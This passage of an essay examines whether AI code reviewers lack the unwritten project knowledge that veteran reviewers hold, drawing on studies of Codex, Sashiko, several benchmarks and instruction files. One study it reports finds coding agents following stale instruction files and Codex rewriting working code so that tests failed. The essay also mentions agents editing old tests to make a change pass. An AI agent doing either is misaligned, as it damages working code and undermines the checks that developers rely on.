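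Veterans also forget. Some of the Microsoft developers LaToza and colleagues surveyed had serious problems understanding their own older code, though far more had serious problems understanding other people's. An outdated memory may do more harm than no memory, because the reviewer trusts it. A veteran who doesn't know that the refund job has moved will reject a correct change to `open_orders` and give a convincing reason.

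Experienced reviewers are often busy. In the Mozilla study, reviewers with longer queues were more likely to miss bugs. By the same calculation as before, going from one waiting review to 19 raised the chance of a miss by about four percentage points, and a tenfold increase in experience lowered it by slightly less. If a project sends every difficult change to the same veteran, the longer queue could cancel the benefit of the veteran's knowledge.

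Maintainers don't always agree on what they want for their project, as the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes in METR's study suggests. A veteran may reject a change because of a fact about the project or only a personal preference, and a newcomer can't easily tell which.

Asking more people can help with gaps in memory and differences of opinion. Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers missed fewer bugs when more developers had commented on the issue. In their model for Mozilla as a whole, going from one commenting developer to four lowered the chance of a miss by about 11 percentage points. The developers may each have known a different part of the system, or a lively discussion may have made the reviewer more careful.

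## What AI reviewers can find out and what they miss

An AI reviewer is a language model that comments on changes or approves them, usually with tools for searching the repository and running code. It did not attend the project's meetings and has no memory of its outages. But it can read more files in a few minutes than a human newcomer could in a day, and some of what a veteran remembers is also in those files. Whether an AI reviewer is in the newcomer's position (premise 5) therefore depends on whether the deciding fact is in the files it can read.

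### From the diff to the comment

An AI reviewer starts with the diff, often together with the title and description. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Meta that uses only the diff and a few unchanged lines around it. That is enough to catch a locally visible defect such as a missing `break`, but not the problem with the `open_orders` change, which filters out the cancelled orders that the refund job needs. That diff reflects only what its author believed, so the model will probably find nothing wrong.

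Many newer AI reviewers also search the repository. If the refund job is there, the model can find it and detect the conflict. It can search this way for every function in every diff, which few human reviewers have time to do. But it can't search the finance team's repository unless somebody gives it access, and it can't read the bookkeeper's script.

A reviewer can find some of what a veteran remembers in the version history. Suppose a developer filtered `open_orders` two years ago and had to undo it. The reviewer can learn why if the developer wrote "this stopped the refunds" in the commit message, but "revert filter" shows only that something went wrong. The history often lacks the reasons a reviewer most needs, because developers seldom record constraints or rejected alternatives.

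A reviewer that can run code could also create a cancelled order, run the refund job on the new list and see that nobody gets a refund, which is plainly wrong. It could run the discount function and confirm that customers at level 2 pay full price, but it would still not know whether the shop wants that.

Next, the reviewer turns its observations into findings and discards the weak ones. Meta's system uses one model to list possible issues and another to score each from 0 to 10, then drops some based on their scores and hand-written rules. Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, works in 11 stages, according to its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. Seven stages examine the change from different angles, including its purpose, memory use and security. The other four merge duplicates, test the concerns against the code, estimate their severity and write the report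 as a polite email.

Filtering makes the reports more reliable, but it tends to remove suspicions about facts outside the repository. A reviewer looking at `open_orders` would be right to suspect that something else depends on the cancelled orders, but if the refund job is outside the repository, the reviewer can't point to any code as evidence. A human reviewer might ask the author anyway. An AI reviewer that asked such a question about every change would soon annoy people, so its developers have good reason to suppress these questions.

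Training can also pass on unwritten rules. Wong and colleagues trained Meta's issue-listing model on about 5,000 past changes with comments from the company's own reviewers, so it could have learned preferences that nobody had written into a guideline. However, they first had a general-purpose model discard the comments it graded as bad. That model may have given bad grades to terse remarks that a teammate would have understood, and so removed some of the comments that relied most on shared knowledge.

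### What OpenAI measured

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In OpenAI's tests on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments when given only the diff, but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further.

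Both recall and *precision*, the share of a reviewer's reports that are right, went up. Trębacz and colleagues show these gains in charts but don't give the numbers. They also varied repository access and code execution together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The figures they do state come from daily use:

- Codex commented on 36% of the PRs that Codex itself had written from start to finish.
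- Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written PRs.
- Within OpenAI, authors changed the code after 52.7% of all its comments.

These are rough measures of precision, since an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They don't show how many defects the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues tested recall separately, and the reviewer found a large share of known serious issues even with little computing time, and more of them in human-written code than in Codex's. But an earlier AI reviewer had found those issues and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include defects that no AI reviewer could have recognised because the deciding fact wasn't recorded in any file.

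Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers ignore a noisy tool. A finding is worth reporting, they argue, if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

Here P is the probability that the finding is correct, S the time it saves if it is, V the time needed to check it and F the harm from a false alarm, measured in hours. Suppose that catching the refund bug saves 20 hours of work, checking a comment takes half an hour, and the trust lost to a false alarm is equivalent to an hour of work. A reviewer that can read the refund job might be 90% sure of the bug, so the expected gain from commenting is 18 − 0.5 − 0.1, or 17.4 hours. A reviewer that can't see the job and puts the chance at 5% gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.95, or −0.45 hours, and should not comment. With these invented numbers, the second reviewer lets the bug through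 even though it suspected the right problem and reasoned correctly.

The Codex team also distinguishes its deployed reviewer from the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code. The training checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer, much like a human newcomer, often has an incomplete specification and changing conventions, and must avoid assuming too much about intent.

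### Three benchmarks of AI review

Benchmarks give firmer figures for recall because they start from a list of known problems.

| Benchmark | Known problems | Models tested | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 defects later reported as bugs | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B; Gemini Code Assist | About 33% at best; Gemini Code Assist 8.1% |
| SWE-PRBench | Human review comments on 100 PRs | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and 4o-mini, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 3 and Small, Llama 3.3 70B | 21–31% from the diff |
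| AACR-Bench | 1,505 review comments on 200 PRs | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24–47% without an agent; 3–10% with one |

The strongest of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. Although CR-Bench-v2 appeared in November 2026, its best reviewers used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models would find. The benchmarks' designs matter more here, because they determine whether any score could show the effect of missing context.

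For CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues took bug reports from open-source Python projects and traced the lines that each fix changed back to the PR that had introduced them. A reviewer succeeds if one of its comments on that PR identifies the bug. The four named models received only the title, description and diff, and couldn't search or run anything. In the better of two set-ups, the model criticised and revised its own review. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, had access to the repository but found fewer defects than every other set-up except one, although 78% of its comments were useful. Access to the repository evidently doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find the relevant information in it.

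Pereira and colleagues tried to filter out bugs that can't be inferred from the code, but their filter was looser than their description suggests. They asked a language model whether a change was a bug fix that more careful review might have made unnecessary, rather than a new feature or a cleanup. The model saw the bug report and the fix but not the original PR, so it could hardly judge whether a reviewer of that PR would have needed outside facts. Some context-dependent defects probably got through the filter, so missing context may explain some of the misses after all. Nobody labelled those defects, so the number of such misses can't be worked out from the 33%.

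Tracing a bug back from its fix also tends to leave out conflicts between new code and old assumptions. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions exposed an unsafe query in another program. If the engineers had repaired only the query, this method would have traced the bug to whoever wrote the query and would not have tested a reviewer on the permissions change.

In SWE-PRBench, Kumar compared the models' comments with those of human reviewers. The paper's summary says the models found 15% to 31% of the issues the humans had raised, but the lowest rate in the results is 21%. All eight models did worse with more context. On a combined score for recall, precision and other qualities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 with the diff and a summary to 0.122 with added code and test outlines. On issues that required knowledge of the surrounding file, its score dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 as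 soon as Kumar added code from that file. According to Kumar, the additions drew the models' attention away from the changed lines.

This doesn't show that repository access hurts. Kumar prepared the context in advance and kept everything, including the diff, to between 2,000 and 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about three to four pages. The average PR in the collection adds 218 lines and removes 63, which would strain that limit even without context. The models also couldn't look anything up, and reading an excerpt somebody else chose is quite different from following a function to the file that calls it. Trębacz and colleagues, who let the model search, found the opposite effect.

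Kumar had no score from human reviewers for comparison. He supposes that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the issues, and cites Bacchelli and Bird, who did not measure such a rate.

AACR-Bench comes closest to a direct test, because Zhang and colleagues labelled each problem by how much a reviewer must see to raise it. Without any retrieved code, GPT-5.2 found 51% of the problems visible in the changed passage, 44% of those that needed the whole file and 43% of those that needed the wider repository or the PR's title and description. Most of the other models showed a similar decline. When the same models worked as agents in Claude Code, which lets them choose what to look up, most did slightly better on problems beyond the changed passage than on those within it. But they commented so rarely that they missed the great majority of both.

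Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fewer problems as an agent, but a larger share of its comments matched a problem. Without extra context, it found 43% of all the problems, and 9% of its comments matched one. As an agent, it found about 10% (or 14%, adding up the results for the three labels), and 40% of its comments matched. GPT-5.2 found 47% of the problems without extra context and 3% as an agent, perhaps partly because it was running inside a rival company's tool.

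A model found 43% of the problems that need the wider repository, even without seeing any of it. The title and description, which every model received, explain some of this. The source of the reference list may explain more. Models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 1,114 of its 1,505 comments, and 80 engineers then checked the candidates. A benchmark built this way favours problems that models tend to notice. It contains few facts that only a maintainer would know, because neither the models nor the outside engineers could have supplied them.

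### Bugs that kernel reviewers had let through

The strongest evidence against treating an AI reviewer as an ordinary newcomer comes from the Linux kernel, whose reviewers include some of the most experienced in open source. Sashiko, which Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced in March 2026, reads the changes that developers send to several kernel mailing lists. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has.

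To test Sashiko, its developers took 1,000 recent fixes with a "Fixes:" tag, which names the earlier change responsible for the bug. They ran Sashiko on those earlier changes, without filtering out hard cases, to see whether it would find the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53% of them, according to Gushchin's announcement, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in full in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*. The project's documentation gives the figure as 53.6%. A couple of months earlier, the rate had been in the low 30s.

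The developers tested Sashiko on bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the reviewers necessarily scored zero. That score doesn't support the documentation's suggestion that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. Suppose that 100 changes each contain a bug and that human reviewers catch 60. The other 40 enter the kernel, and Sashiko then finds 53% of them, or 21. Using both would catch 81 of the 100, which is a large improvement, but it is unknown how many of the 60 Sashiko would have caught by itself. To say which is better, someone would have to test Sashiko on bugs that people did catch.

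Some of the human "misses" may also be cases where nobody looked closely. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of review of the kernel's memory-management code. In its 2024 sample, 53% of the proposed changes received no review on the mailing list, and a single maintainer wrote 13.7% of the maintainers' replies. Many of those proposals never entered the kernel, so the unreviewed share of accepted changes is probably lower. Still, an AI reviewer that reads every change can find problems in the ones nobody reviewed.

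Even with these reservations, the result is impressive. Stoakes, a maintainer of the memory-management code, reported that Sashiko had found real bugs in his own changes, and he fixed them. A model with no history in the project found mistakes that his long experience with the code had not prevented.

### Whether those bugs broke unwritten rules

If the bugs Sashiko found broke rules that hold for all software, its success is weak evidence about unwritten knowledge. Its developers haven't published a breakdown of the 1,000 bugs, but its review stages suggest that it is good at finding mistakes that a programmer from outside the project would agree are bugs. Most of the seven stages that examine the change look for mistakes such as unhandled errors, memory leaks, tasks that wait for each other forever, and code that reads past the end of a buffer.

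Even so, recognising them can take project knowledge. "Don't change shared data without holding the lock" is a general rule, but a reviewer has to know which lock protects which data. Sashiko can often infer this from the code. It also receives notes that the developer Chris Mason and others wrote for AI reviewers about particular parts of the kernel. Gushchin credits the rise from the low 30s to better models, a better review procedure and those notes. So some of the improvement came from writing down project knowledge, but the published figures don't show how much.

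Gushchin also thinks that 100% is out of reach, because some of the bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code. A reviewer would catch many of these by building the kernel or running it on the right machine, without any unwritten knowledge from colleagues.

Design decisions are a better place to look for unwritten rules. Lin and colleagues sorted a sample of replies on the memory-management list and found that people had written 92.7% of them and automatic tools the rest. Design was the main subject of 40% of all the replies, compared with 12% for style and 8% for security. The sample had only 20 emails a year, but the order of these three subjects is clear.

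In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on such decisions. In one case, a change had to clear a large block of memory so that old data wouldn't leak. The developer used a function that clears memory as fast as possible, and a reviewer suggested another that pauses regularly to let other tasks run. Both functions clear the memory correctly, and the better choice depends on how the kernel is configured. Kernel developers had discussed the same trade-off in April 2025 while reviewing an unrelated change. Their discussion was recorded in an email archive rather than the repository, under a subject that a reviewer of the new change had no reason to open.

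To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues used language models to analyse 600 review discussions from the same part of the kernel. About 60% involved at least one choice between plausible designs, and in 34% an earlier discussion had dealt with a similar problem. The 34% figure is probably too low, since the models compared each problem with only the eight most similar earlier ones. A reviewer that could search the archive well might therefore recover the reasoning behind many decisions that the repository doesn't explain. But the kernel is an unusually good case because its developers argue by public email, which leaves an archive that a company settling such questions in meetings doesn't have.

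Zhou and colleagues then gave AI reviewers 72 sets of changes on which human reviewers later raised 79 design trade-offs. They scored the AI reviewers by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. Sashiko did best among the existing tools with 0.213, roughly the score of a reviewer that found a fifth of the trade-offs and was right in a fifth of its reports. A new system that also drew on past discussions scored 0.259. The improvement held for three agent systems and four underlying models, but the past discussions may not account for most of it. When Zhou and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, the largest gain came from a procedure for planning the review and checking its findings.

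This result can't be fairly compared with Sashiko's 53%, because F1 also penalises false reports and the two tests use different changes. The reference list also contains only the points that particular reviewers happened to raise, and an AI reviewer might make other good ones. Still, the AI reviewers had a copy of the code as it stood at the time but rarely raised the questions that kernel developers considered worth discussing. This is the best available evidence that AI reviewers are weaker on a project's own design rules than on general programming mistakes.

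The old discussions are also hard to use. Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning was often scattered across several replies, and that a relevant precedent might concern different code and use different words. The precedent may no longer apply. A reviewer that cites a 2022 decision without checking whether its conditions still hold makes the same mistake as a veteran who doesn't know that the refund job has moved.

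### Can a model have a theory of the program?

Naur believed that only someone with a theory of a program can distinguish a change that fits its design from a patch that merely works. If a language model can't build such a theory, better search will not make it a good judge of design.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks AI agents can build a theory of a program, at least to some extent. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he points out that agents make working changes to real programs, which seems to require some understanding of them. He concedes that an agent might only be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or building a small theory that is good enough for one change. He puts more weight on how agents look for bugs. Their logs show them forming a hypothesis about how the system works, testing it, revising it and trying again. He doesn't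 believe anyone could find bugs in a million lines of code without building a theory.

His doubts are about memory, because an agent has to build its theory of the project from scratch each time it starts, and on Naur's view no document can fully preserve that theory between sessions. An AI reviewer would therefore always be like someone reading the project for the first time. The human reviewers in Bosu and colleagues' study became much more useful after reviewing the same file a few times. An agent that forgets everything doesn't get that benefit, though it can reread its old reviews if the project keeps them.

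The essay *Holding A Theory* argues that models cannot hold a theory of a system, however well they follow the traces a theory leaves in code. Goedecke also mentions a more general objection, that only human minds can have theories at all. He has some sympathy for it as metaphysics, but says that in practice it hardly matters whether a model's theory is "real" if the model tests hypotheses and answers questions about the system correctly.

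For code review, Goedecke's practical test seems right, but it has to cover everything Naur expected of a theory, including a justification for each part of the program. An agent's debugging logs are evidence that it can work out how the parts of a program interact, but weaker evidence that it knows why they are there. The code for the shop's discount shows how the membership levels work but not what the sales department promised customers at level 2, so a model that has understood every line may still have to invent a justification. A human newcomer would have the same trouble in the first week, but could learn the reason by talking to colleagues.

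Goedecke rejects about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick look, often because they didn't account for something he knows about the system. Only about 10% ends up in a PR. These are one engineer's estimates, and he may be unusually strict. They suggest that the agents' theories of the system are good enough to produce plausible work, but that he still needs his own to choose among the results.

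### False alarms

Missing context also leads reviewers to object to correct code. An AI reviewer that doesn't know the shop's checkout blocks empty baskets will report a bug in the average-price function, and the author has to check the comment and explain why it is wrong. After enough false reports, people stop reading the comments, including the correct ones.

Kernel developers disagree widely about how often Sashiko raises false positives. According to its documentation, limited manual checks put the false-positive rate "well within 20% range", with most of them in a grey zone. Another *Re: Introduce Sashiko* message (Gushchin, 2026) quotes Stoakes's estimate that about half of the comments on one set of his own changes were noise. In May 2026, *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026) put the rate at roughly 80% to 90%. Kozlowski was replying to a colleague who trusted Sashiko's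 reviews significantly more than human ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) describes a dispute between Stoakes and Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory step for memory-management changes. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews with a hit, not the share of correct comments. For example, if ten reviews have five comments each, and six of the reviews have exactly one correct comment while the rest have none, the hit rate is 60%, but 44 of the 50 comments (88%) are false alarms. Morton's and Kozlowski's figures could therefore both be accurate.

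It also matters whether a correct comment about somebody else's bug counts as noise. Sashiko reads the code around a change, so it can find old bugs that the author didn't introduce. Exelbierd checked how often this happens and found that most reviews contained no such comments, but those that did often had several, according to LWN's *Exelbierd*, a news item about his post. The project may be glad to know about an old bug even if an author who wanted to change three lines is not. The argument eventually reached Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, who called AI a tool and "clearly a useful one", according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026).

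Some false alarms have causes other than missing context. In SWE-PRBench, between 19% and 42% of the models' comments, depending on the model, made false claims about the code or referred to code that wasn't there. Knowing more about the project would not necessarily prevent those errors. Other mistakes seem to come from missing project knowledge. Lin and colleagues built a reviewer called FLINT that first distils rules from past discussions among kernel developers. One such rule is that code that must never get stuck needs a fallback whenever it requests memory, in case the request fails. FLINT's false-positive rate was 35%, compared with about 56% for the model without this system. FLINT also checks its findings in several stages, so the rules alone can't explain the whole difference.

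Developers can reduce false alarms without adding any knowledge by telling the reviewer to report only what it is sure of. Gushchin believes that Mason's original instructions did this and made the reviewer miss real bugs. In *CR-Bench*, the earlier version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) likewise found that pressing a reviewer to look for more bugs produced more noise. In the November version, having the model revise its own review improved both bug detection and the share of useful comments. Evidently, a better procedure can sometimes avoid the trade-off between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms.

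More project knowledge can make a reviewer surer of real defects and quicker to dismiss false ones. Gushchin expects even a short list of "high-level concepts which are hard to grasp from the code" would help Sashiko find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. He thinks the maintainers of each part of the kernel should own these notes. Stoakes hoped to contribute some for memory management, if he could find the time.

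## Writing the context down, and other ways to check behaviour

The most obvious remedy is for someone who knows a fact that reviewers lack to write it down, as in the notes Gushchin wants for Sashiko. This works only if that person realises the fact is worth recording and the reviewer finds it while it is still true.

### Decision records and instruction files

A *decision record* is a short document that explains what a team decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. One for `open_orders`, the function that the shop's refund job relies on, might read:

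> `open_orders` includes cancelled orders until we have refunded the customer, because the nightly refund job needs them. We considered a separate list for refunds but wanted one definition of "open". We should reconsider this if the refund job moves.

A reviewer who reads this record can reject the new filter within a minute. The record includes the constraint and the rejected alternative, which commit messages usually lack, and its last sentence helps a reader judge whether it is out of date. But someone looking at a one-line diff may not know the record exists.

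Instruction files for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, avoid that problem. The agent's software loads them before the model starts work, so the model doesn't have to search for them. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub and found such a file in 26.3% of them. Among the projects with a file, the median length was 818 words. Zarzycki used language models to classify the statements and estimated that about half were rules and 30% were descriptions.

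About 74% of the instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence. Without the reason, a reviewer can still enforce "never filter `open_orders`", but can't tell whether the rule still applies after the refund job has moved, or whether it covers a filter that removes test orders.

### OpenAI's all-Codex product

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a product for which Codex agents wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the repository had about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 PRs. The three engineers who started the project described tasks and checked results. They could review PRs but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing.

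Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it. If the team agreed on a design in a chat, the agents knew no more about it than an employee hired three months later. The engineers therefore moved more and more of what they knew into the repository.

The team first tried one large AGENTS.md. It left less room in the agents' context for the task and the code, it went out of date quickly, and the agents couldn't distinguish current rules from outdated ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans with decision logs. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and link to one another, and an agent runs regularly to find any that no longer match the code. When documenting a rule wasn't enough, the team enforced it with code. For example, a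 check rejects changes that break the fixed order in which parts of the program may depend on each other.

This is good evidence that a team can run a real product mostly on written knowledge, at least for five months. But the engineers started with an empty repository, so they had no ten-year-old decisions to reconstruct. Lopopolo doesn't say how many bugs got through, and says the team doesn't yet know how the design will hold up over years. The method also can't record a fact that no engineer thinks to mention.

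### Controlled tests of instruction files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The model-written files lowered the success rate slightly, on these tasks and on 300 others from popular projects, and raised costs by more than 20%.

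The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. Many of the files contained overviews of the repository, but these didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear benefit in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without the context and 56% with it. Codex passed 59% without it and 57% or 53% with it, depending on how Khatri supplied it. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed even a large effect.

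Khatri examined four near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge. In one, the agent had found the relevant rule in the code but implemented the check wrongly. Another case is more debatable. The project wanted its software to renew a login token proactively, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a choice of pattern, but unless the task made the project's preference clear, that preference is the kind of fact a newcomer lacks.

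Neither experiment is a good test of whether a file can supply unwritten facts. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, a model that could see the correct solution rewrote each task description to make it precise, so the description should already have contained most of what decided whether a solution was right. Khatri used general guides to style and structure, and left open whether a fact the agent can't infer would help. Both experiments also tested agents that write code, not ones that review it.

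One small result suggests that a warning about slow tests might be a useful line. The file for a compiler project included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, though Khatri could compare only four tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests that narrow rules may be useful when they prevent a known failure, and argues that text an agent loads every time must be useful enough to justify loading it. By that standard, a sentence about the refunds is more worth including than a description of the shop's folders.

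### When the file is out of date

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. This happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90% of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

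Xu and Wu argue that agents follow the documentation file over existing code because the file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. They added one sentence to the user's instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation and asking the agent to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%.

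A reviewer should not follow the first half of that sentence, which says to trust the code. In the discount function, the comment is right and the code is wrong, so a reviewer that trusted the code would accept the bug. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file, not the code, was outdated. The second half, which says to report the conflict, is more useful for review because someone who knows the project can then decide which side is wrong.

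It isn't clear how many instruction files are stale. Xu and Wu cite a count from 441 company repositories, where 74% of these files never changed after the first version. In the popular public projects Zarzycki studied, 82% of the instructions had at least one later edit. But edits don't guarantee accuracy. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for its agents still named version 18 for 13 days.

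### Notes that AI wrote at Meta

Meta (2026) used AI to write the notes as well as read them. More than 50 specialised agents read every file in a data pipeline of over 4,100 files across several repositories. They answered five questions about each module, including how people usually modify it, what depends on it and what knowledge is hidden in its comments. They produced 59 files of notes, each 25 to 35 lines long, and documented more than 50 patterns that aren't obvious from the code.

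In one of these patterns, two modes use different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names produces wrong output but no error. In another, dozens of values are labelled "deprecated", but deleting them would break compatibility with stored data. A newcomer would probably approve a PR that removed them.

Traces of this knowledge were probably scattered through the code and comments, where few people had time to piece them together. Meta says it had existed only in engineers' heads, but that can't be quite right if the agents found it by reading files. The method can therefore recover facts that are hard to find, but not a promise that someone made to a customer over the phone.

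In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the notes used about 40% fewer tool calls. Meta doesn't report whether they made fewer mistakes. Meta argues that research finding no benefit from AI-written files used famous projects, which the models already knew from training. That objection is fair for part of the evidence, but Gloaguen and colleagues also found no benefit in 12 lesser-known projects. Those projects were still public, so the result could differ for a company's private code.

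The most promising part for a reviewer may be an index of dependencies across the repositories. According to Meta, finding what depends on a piece of code takes about 200 tokens with the index, compared with about 6,000 when searching through the files. If the shop had an index that included the finance team's repository, a tool could look up what depends on each function that a PR changes and list the refund job, even if nobody suspected a problem.

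### Giving an AI reviewer the rules or more of the code

*SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested written rules on an automated code reviewer. Experienced developers at the company HiThink Research wrote 140 rules for its Java code, covering subjects from security to business logic. The system checks each change in two ways. In the first, several copies of a model compare the code with the rules, and another model merges their findings. In the second, a model looks for problems without seeing the rules, and the system then retrieves any related rules to confirm or reject each suspected problem. Wang and colleagues added the second check because a model given a checklist may overlook problems the checklist doesn't cover.

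Developers adopted 117 of the system's 279 suggestions, or 42%, compared with 55 of 248, or 22%, from the same model without the rules. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 90.9%. The adoption rate was 37% with only the direct comparison switched on and 29% with only the open search. The rules probably account for much of the gain, but the system also combined the answers of several copies of the model, which could have improved the suggestions by itself.

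Like OpenAI's figures for Codex, the adoption rate doesn't measure how many defects the system missed. Developers may also find it harder to refuse a suggestion that cites a company rule. In interviews, they liked being able to see the rule behind each suggestion but worried about the work of maintaining 140 rules.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to recall. Its dataset contained 1,438 changes to Go code that had each drawn a comment from a human reviewer. A model, DeepSeek-V3, reviewed the same changes, and a second model revised the code according to DeepSeek-V3's comments. A review counted as a success if any of its comments led to exactly the revision that the developer had made. The human comments led to that revision only 36% of the time, so 36% is roughly the highest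 score to expect.

| What DeepSeek-V3 received | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The changed passage only | 21.8% |
| Plus random code from files in the same commit | 23.0% |
| Plus the surrounding function and similar code from those files | 25.6% |
| Plus definitions and uses of the names in the changed lines | 24.9% |

Well-chosen context helped, but random code produced about a third of the gain. The last addition made the result slightly worse, much as extra context had in SWE-PRBench. In one case, the model flagged a call that contained "http" instead of "tls", but no longer did so once it had the additional definitions. All of the context came from the repository, so the experiment measures the value of better search, not the value of facts that nobody wrote down.

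### Rules inferred from common practice

Another of the Go changes added a function that used version V1alpha1 of an API, while a matching function in a neighbouring file used V1beta1. After the model had seen that file, it suggested the newer version, as the human reviewer had. It could infer the rule from the matching function, without a document stating it.

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) turned this kind of comparison into a general method, because the rules a system must obey are often undocumented. The method treats code as evidence of what its programmers believed. If one line uses the data at a memory address, the programmer must have believed the address was valid. If the next line checks whether the address is empty, that implies a belief that it might not be valid, which conflicts with the first. A tool can report the conflict without determining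 which belief is true.

Other beliefs are only probable, and the tool has to judge them by how often programmers act on them. Suppose that 200 functions in the shop change an order's status, and that 199 of them then write an entry in a log. The exception is probably a mistake. If three out of four functions did so, it might be a coincidence. One way to rank such cases is a z-score, where n is the number of places in which the rule could apply, k the number that follow it, and p the share one might expect without any rule:

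z = (k/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p set to a strict 0.9, the first pattern scores about 4.5 and the second scores −1, so the tool would report the missing log entry first.

This method depends on repetition. The shop has only one refund job that needs cancelled orders in `open_orders`, so there is no common practice for the new filter to break. The discount for level 2 customers is also a rule that applies only once. Even where there is a common practice, it can be wrong. While a project is moving from V1alpha1 to V1beta1, the first function to use the new version is the exception, even though it is correct.

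Review comments are another record of common practice. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, had AI models turn 4,176 comments and summaries by 12 reviewers on one team into 57 checks, then apply them to about 500 recent PRs. More than half of the PRs failed at least one check, and reviewers had not raised 71% of the roughly 700 issues found. Most of the unraised issues seem to have done little immediate harm. Of the 345 that the models could trace, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most.

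Some of the checks also reflected the preferences of a few people. Only half of the reviewers had ever raised the most common architecture rule. Somebody still has to decide whether the project should adopt a rule inferred from reviewers' habits.

### Tests and the people who write them

A test can check for the correct behaviour only if its author knew what that behaviour was. The test that came with the `open_orders` change is based on its author's mistake, so it passes. A colleague who knew about the refunds could have written a test that creates a cancelled order and checks that the refund job finds it.

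Older tests are therefore better evidence of the author's intention than tests added with the change. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the projects' original tests exposed most of the harmful rewrites. For the same reason, a reviewer should be suspicious when a PR edits an old test to make it pass. Some projects forbid this in their instructions to agents, though Zarzycki found such a rule in only 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests.

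A test in one repository can also protect code in another. The finance team could add a test to the shop's repository that fails if the list stops including cancelled orders. The team only has to do this once, but it first has to realise that the shop's developers might change the list.

David Poll, quoted in Conffab's *Code Review Is Not About Catching Bugs*, says that tests show whether the code does what its author intended, monitoring shows what the system is doing, and reviewers judge whether the intention was right. This is true of the author's own tests, but a test written by someone else can show that the intention was wrong.

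### Running the changed program

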